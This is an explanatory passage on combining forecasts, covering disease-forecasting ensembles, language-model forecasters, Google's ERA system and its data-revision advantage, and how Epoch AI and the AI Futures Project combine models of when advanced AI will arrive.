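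It is harder to tell in advance which models will make different errors. Becker and colleagues found no clear advantage for ensembles that mixed types of model over ensembles of a single type, such as statistical models. A direct measure of how much the forecasts differed did not predict accuracy either. They describe this as contrary to Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, but a more varied ensemble may also contain worse models.

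Taylor and Taylor's results illustrate the trade-off. Many of their models were compartmental, meaning they track how people move between groups such as susceptible, infected and recovered. The mean of the compartmental models alone had a 5% better WIS than the mean of all the models. The median, which is less affected by poor forecasts, did better when it included all the models.

### Combining AI forecasters

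Language models can now forecast too, and they make the value of diversity easy to test because researchers can ask the same model the same question repeatedly. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, gave five language models 113 yes-or-no questions from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether Discord would announce plans to sell shares to the public before July 2025. The models were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b trained further on forecasting questions. Each received the same kind of background research and answered every question three times.

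The researchers then looked for the best way to divide five forecasts per question among the models. The best combination used two from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. To measure each model's importance, they removed it and found the best combination without it. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, removing Grok lowered the score by about 1.7 points and removing the specially trained model lowered it by about 0.6. Removing either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could replace the other. Grok was only third in accuracy on its own, but its forecasts differed more from those of the other leading models.

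These differences are small for a sample of 113 questions, and Aitchison and colleagues give no confidence intervals. They also chose the best team and scored it on the same questions, which inflates its score. Because they allowed at most three forecasts from any model, a team of five had to include at least two models. Their tests with continuous weights are better evidence for mixing, because one model could receive all the weight. Mixing GPT-5 with Gemini added at most about 0.6 points to the better of the two, while including the specially trained model added about 2.7.

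The five models had similar accuracy, which favours combining them. But when many equally accurate models have errors that correlate at 0.6, their average has only about 22% less error than each model alone, so a model that beats its rivals by more than that would also beat their average. Combining it with the weaker forecasts may still improve accuracy if they get less weight. If a model's typical error is 20% smaller than an ensemble's and the two errors correlate at 0.6, averaging the two equally is slightly worse than using the model alone, but giving the ensemble about 24% of the weight reduces the error variance to 6% below the model's.

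*Chronos-2* (2026) describes what may be such a model, a general-purpose forecasting model with no special training on the diseases it forecast. The model beat the ensemble of Europe's RespiCast hub at longer horizons, especially for acute respiratory infections. Its developers suggest adding it to existing ensembles.

Google's Empirical Research Assistance system (ERA) is a more prominent challenge to ensembles. It uses a language model to write forecasting programs, scores them on past data and keeps rewriting the promising ones. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, tested ERA on US COVID-19 admissions in the 2024–25 season. For each forecasting period, ERA selected a program using the preceding six weeks of data. Its forecasts had an average WIS of 26, compared with 29 for the Hub's ensemble. In a separate test,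 14 of more than 30 generated models beat the ensemble. With that many candidates and only three weekly forecast dates, all in April 2025, some may have won by luck.

The season-long result had a different problem, which is that hospitals correct their figures for weeks after first reporting them. Aygün and colleagues used the data as they stood on 1 May 2025 for the whole season, while the teams behind the Hub's ensemble had to work with the first reports. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, grouped the forecasts by how much the latest figure was later revised. Where the revision was 1% or less, ERA and the ensemble had the same WIS. Where it was more than 25%, ERA's WIS was 31% lower. Nine of the 1,430 cases accounted for a fifth of ERA's total lead. They conclude that the revised data explain virtually all of ERA's lead, although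 matching the ensemble with one selected program is still impressive.

Experiments that recombine stored forecasts largely avoid hindsight, because those forecasts contain only what their teams knew at the time. A new model run on old data can still benefit from hindsight, even if researchers hide the outcomes from it. Such a test can show that a method is promising, but only forecasts submitted in advance can show that it works under the conditions a public-health agency faces.

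The following winter (2025–26), Google submitted forecasts in advance for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that these forecasts consistently matched or beat the official ensembles. Google Research (2026) reported in April that they were at or near the top of the public leaderboards for influenza and COVID-19. Nicholas Reich, who runs those leaderboards, is a consultant on the project and a co-author of the paper, but the forecasts were on record before the outcomes were known.

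Here, one ensemble beat another. The new system combined many machine-written models that used different methods, whereas the earlier one selected a single program. Google also changed the system in other ways, so we cannot tell from the result how much of its success came from combining. Bracher and Funk add that the relative performance of forecasting models can change markedly over time.

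## Combining models of when advanced AI will arrive

An AI timeline model gives a probability distribution for when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Disease forecasters learn within weeks how far off they were, but a timeline model predicts a single event that may be decades away. Researchers still combine timeline models, but they have to choose the models, the weights and the method of combining them without past scores to guide them.

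### Epoch AI's combination

Some timeline models extrapolate a measurable trend, such as growth in computing power or in the length of the tasks AI can complete. One influential example is researcher Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model, which forecasts the arrival of transformative AI, or AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. It estimates the computation needed to train such a system from biological analogies, such as the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime. The estimates range from about 10^24 to 10^52 operations. Cotra weights them by judgement, and the model then calculates when a developer could afford that much computation, given trends in hardware, algorithms and spending.

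Other models use base rates. Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors model treats AI research as a series of trials that have all failed so far. Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance of success after n failures as 1/(n + 2), so 64 failed years since the field began in 1956 would imply about a 1.5% chance for the next year. The rule also implies a 50% chance in the first year, which is far too high for AI, so Davidson uses variants that start lower.

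People's judgements are a different kind of input. A survey pools opinions, and the respondents may already have taken the models into account.

In 2023, Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, reviewed five models and five judgement-based forecasts and combined each group separately. Eight staff members weighted each model by how likely its assumptions and method were to be essentially right, and each judgement-based forecast by how likely the forecaster was to be well calibrated. Epoch AI then averaged their weights.

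| Forecast | Weight | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Models* | | | | |
| Biological anchors | 0.50 | 47% | 78% | 2052 |
| Semi-informative priors | 0.28 | 11% | 20% | after 2100 |
| Phase transitions (gaps between past leaps in economic growth) | 0.16 | 8% | 21% | after 2100 |
| Insights (rate of major AI discoveries) | 0.03 | 8% | 15% | after 3000 |
| Brain emulation (when a simulated human brain becomes feasible) | 0.03 | 25% | 88% | 2064 |
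| Models combined | | 27% | 54% | 2089 |
| *Judgements* | | | | |
| Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters | 0.40 | 60% | 89% | 2043 |
| Metaculus users | 0.23 | 63% | 83% | 2039 |
| Cotra's personal forecast | 0.17 | 60% | 97% | 2040 |
| Holden Karnofsky, in a series of essays | 0.12 | 44% | 67% | 2060 |
| AI Impacts survey of 738 AI researchers | 0.08 | 40% | 74% | 2059 |
| Judgements combined | | 57% | 88% | 2045 |

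Epoch AI combined the models by averaging their probabilities, weighting each model by the chance that its assumptions are true. To get the probability of transformative AI by a given date, it multiplied each model's weight by the probability the model gives if its assumptions hold, then added the results. Strictly, this requires exactly one of the five models to be right. Since the weights add up to one, the method doesn't allow for the possibility that all five are wrong.

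The judgements were combined by taking the geometric mean of their odds. If two forecasters give probabilities of 10% and 50%, their odds are 1/9 and 1. The geometric mean of those odds is 1/3, which corresponds to a probability of 25%. A simple average of the two probabilities would be 30%.

The combined median of 2089 is fragile. Between 2050 and 2100 the models' combined probability rises by only about half a percentage point a year, so a change of five points moves the median by about nine years. Applying other weights to the same five models gives these results:

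| Weights | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff average | 29% | 51% |
| Every model equal | 20% | 44% |
| Half to the three base-rate models, half to the other two | 23% | 51% |
| Staff member who trusted biological anchors least (0.14) | 16% | 33% |
| Staff member who trusted it most (0.83) | 41% | 69% |

The first row differs slightly from Epoch AI's published result because Epoch AI fitted a smooth curve to each forecast before averaging. Equal weights, which did well in disease forecasting, would have moved the median past 2100. That median would also have depended on which models happened to be on the list, since three of the five use base rates.

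### Averaging probabilities or averaging dates

Epoch AI warned that its combined model forecast was even more sensitive to the method of averaging than to the weights. Suppose model A has a median of 2032 and a 90% range of 2028 to 2040, while model B has a median of 2060 and a range of 2040 to 2100. The probability of arrival by 2040 is 95% under A and 5% under B. The average is 50%, so averaging probabilities gives a median of 2040. The combined 90% range runs from soon after 2028 to shortly before 2100. The combined distribution has two humps, and its median falls in the dip between them, at a date that is unlikely under either model.

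Averaging quantiles means averaging dates. The median becomes 2046, halfway between 2032 and 2060, and the 90% range becomes 2034 to 2070. This combination gives a 5% chance of arrival before 2034, although model A gives more than 50%. Averaging probabilities instead gives a chance of more than 25% for the same period.

Averaging probabilities is better if one of the two models is right and nobody knows which, because it keeps both possibilities open. Averaging quantiles makes more sense if both models are noisy estimates of the same thing, since their errors may partly cancel. Disease forecasters could compare the two methods on thousands of outcomes, but people forecasting the arrival of AI have no such outcomes and can only choose between the methods by argument.

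Averaging dates also fails when a model allows for the milestone never arriving. If a model gives "never" a 20% chance, it has no mean arrival year. Its quantiles above 80% are also "never", and averaging those with any date still gives "never", so the combined forecast keeps the full 20% even if the other model gives "never" no chance. Averaging the two models' probabilities gives 10%. Very late dates cause a similar problem. Even if "after 2100" and "after 3000" in Epoch AI's table meant exactly 2100 and 3000, the weighted average of the five models' medians would be 2102, and the true average is probably much later.

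Another problem, raised in a reader's comment on Epoch AI's review, is that brain emulation is a separate route to advanced AI. If models describe separate routes, advanced AI arrives when the first route succeeds. The biological anchors model gives a 47% chance by 2050 and the brain emulation model gives 25%, for an average of 36%. But if the routes were independent, the chance that at least one had succeeded by then would be 1 − (0.53 × 0.75), or 60%. A reply noted that many of the other models already implicitly allow for brain emulation, so they don't describe fully separate routes.

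### How current forecasters combine methods

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, updates its forecasts several times a year. Its main milestone has been the Automated Coder, an AI so capable that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version of the group's current model used time horizons, which measure the length of software tasks AI can complete, to predict when the Automated Coder would arrive.

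That method depended heavily on how quickly growth in time horizons would accelerate. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) pointed out that this one parameter, out of 33, could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR, which measures the time horizons, offered a model with eight parameters instead. This sensitivity is a good reason to combine models, because a forecast from a single model depends on that model's least certain parameter.

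*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two methods in August. One uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Its simplest form assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. The other method extrapolates the leading AI developer's revenue to a level that the forecasters guess would correspond to an Automated Coder.

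The AI Futures Project ran the three methods separately and combined them in a weighted mixture, with the most weight on uplift. Each author chose their own weights and then adjusted the result by hand. Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%. Eli Lifland moved the date later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model, as he had done with an earlier model that he now thinks was too fast.

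The project publishes the authors' forecasts side by side instead of averaging them. In August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030. Their medians span just over two years, but the dates by which they were 90% confident ranged from April 2030 for Kokotajlo to October 2070 for Lifland. These forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

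These forecasts have also changed a lot. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation about three to five years later than the group's previous models had. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the dates earlier, mainly because AI coding had progressed faster than the group expected.

| Median for the Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
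| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In August the three methods gave similar dates, but this was weak evidence that the forecast was robust, because the same people chose the parameters for all three methods and the methods shared one underlying model of how AI progresses. The authors took the agreement as a somewhat encouraging sign, but acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased toward parameters that confirmed their views.

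Less than three months later they changed their forecasts sharply. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI's own contribution. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive August distribution had implied less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

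They responded by comparing several simple extrapolations with a filtered version of their main model, which keeps only the simulated futures that match the new estimate. They were now forecasting the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The filtered model gave a median of February 2027, and the simple extrapolations mostly gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They all concluded that this milestone would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Lifland's August median for the Automated Coder, a lesser milestone, had been more than two years later.

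Several of these methods use METR's estimate or figures from Anthropic, so an error in either would bias them in the same direction. METR said it would not be surprised if the true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that forecasts should move earlier but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

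### What carries over from other fields

The algebra of averaging still applies to forecasts of when AI will arrive. If it arrives in 2031, the mean of the medians of models A and B, 2046, has a squared error of 225, compared with an average of 421 for the two medians. But model A alone would have been off by one year instead of fifteen. In disease forecasting, ensembles also beat most of their component models, which only a record of many outcomes could show. AI forecasts have no such record, since none of the milestones has clearly arrived, and most will arrive only once.

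There are also few models to average, and Epoch AI weights them so unevenly that its average would reduce independent errors only about as much as an equal average of 2.8 models. And the errors are not independent, because forecasters read each other's work. A reader commenting on Epoch AI's review pointed out that Metaculus users and Samotsvety already drew on biological anchors, and that Cotra and Karnofsky influenced each other heavily through conversation. The reader called this an "echo chamber effect" and so gave more weight to base-rate models.

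Cotra's personal forecast came from an updated version of biological anchors, so this model affected at least four of the ten forecasts. Another reader noticed that the two groups' medians, 2089 and 2045, average 2067, and asked how much weight each group should get. Averaging the medians would count biological anchors several times.

The forecasts also concern different events. Samotsvety forecast a system that could pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to convince people in conversation that it is human. The brain emulation model forecasts when it will be possible to scan and simulate a brain. An Automated Coder could arrive years before either. When two forecasts have different medians because they use different milestones, their average doesn't estimate when either milestone will be reached.

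### When an average hides the disagreement

People can accept a model's inputs and still reject its conclusion. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 80 superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) and 89 experts made predictions about catastrophic risks and AI. Epoch AI's Direct Approach is a model that estimates the computation needed for transformative AI from the rate at which language models improve with scale. Rose Hadshar and the institute later replaced the model's default inputs for algorithmic progress, current spending and growth in spending with some of the tournament's predictions.

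| | Default inputs | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's median | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Model's probability by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Forecasters' direct answer for 2070 | – | 3.75% | 16% |

For the direct answers, transformative AI meant a year in which the world economy grew to more than 15% above its previous peak. Some of the gap may come from this definition, since AI could become very capable without causing such growth. The rest of the model was Epoch AI's, so its output did not fully reflect the forecasters' views.

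Epoch AI's own reasoning about models gives a rough measure of how little the forecasters trusted this one. If the model would give 53% when its assumptions hold, the superforecasters' total probability of 3.75% implies at most a 7% chance that they do. For the experts, the limit is about 25%. Averaging 53% and 3.75% gives 28% but hides the useful finding that the disagreement is mostly about whether enough computation would transform the economy, and much less about how fast computation will grow.

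One reply is to assign weight to families of models before individual models, so that three similar models don't count three times. This raised Epoch AI's probability for 2100 to 51%, from 44% with equal weights. But someone still has to decide which models belong together and how much weight to give each family.

Forecasters can also publish the spread of forecasts along with any average. Epoch AI did this and let readers set their own weights. The AI Futures Project publishes separate forecasts, which has the same advantage. However, Lifland, replying to a comment on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, found it somewhat concerning that his and Kokotajlo's forecasts had not converged. Another commenter preferred that forecasters keep their different views, and suggested scrutinising the others only if one forecaster clearly did better on near-term questions.

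Near-term predictions can be scored, which provides some of the testing that timeline models lack. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and later revised this to about 75%. Even this result depends on the averaging method. Averaging by category of prediction gave 58% to 66%, while the mean across individual predictions was 75% and the median was 84%.

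Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did better but still underestimated it. For the most part, only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly. Averaging the forecasts of superforecasters, experts and the public would also have underestimated progress, because all three groups erred in the same direction. The result is a reason to give the superforecasters' 3.75% less weight, but it doesn't test their view that AI will not cause explosive economic growth.

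Scoring near-term progress works best for models that predict it. The AI Futures Project's model includes claims about coding speed that researchers can check within months, but base-rate models don't predict benchmarks or uplift. Researchers can score them only on whether transformative AI has arrived, which will distinguish poorly between models for years. Biological anchors gives an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, and semi-informative priors gives 6%. If it has not arrived by then, the evidence will favour semi-informative priors by only 94 to 92.
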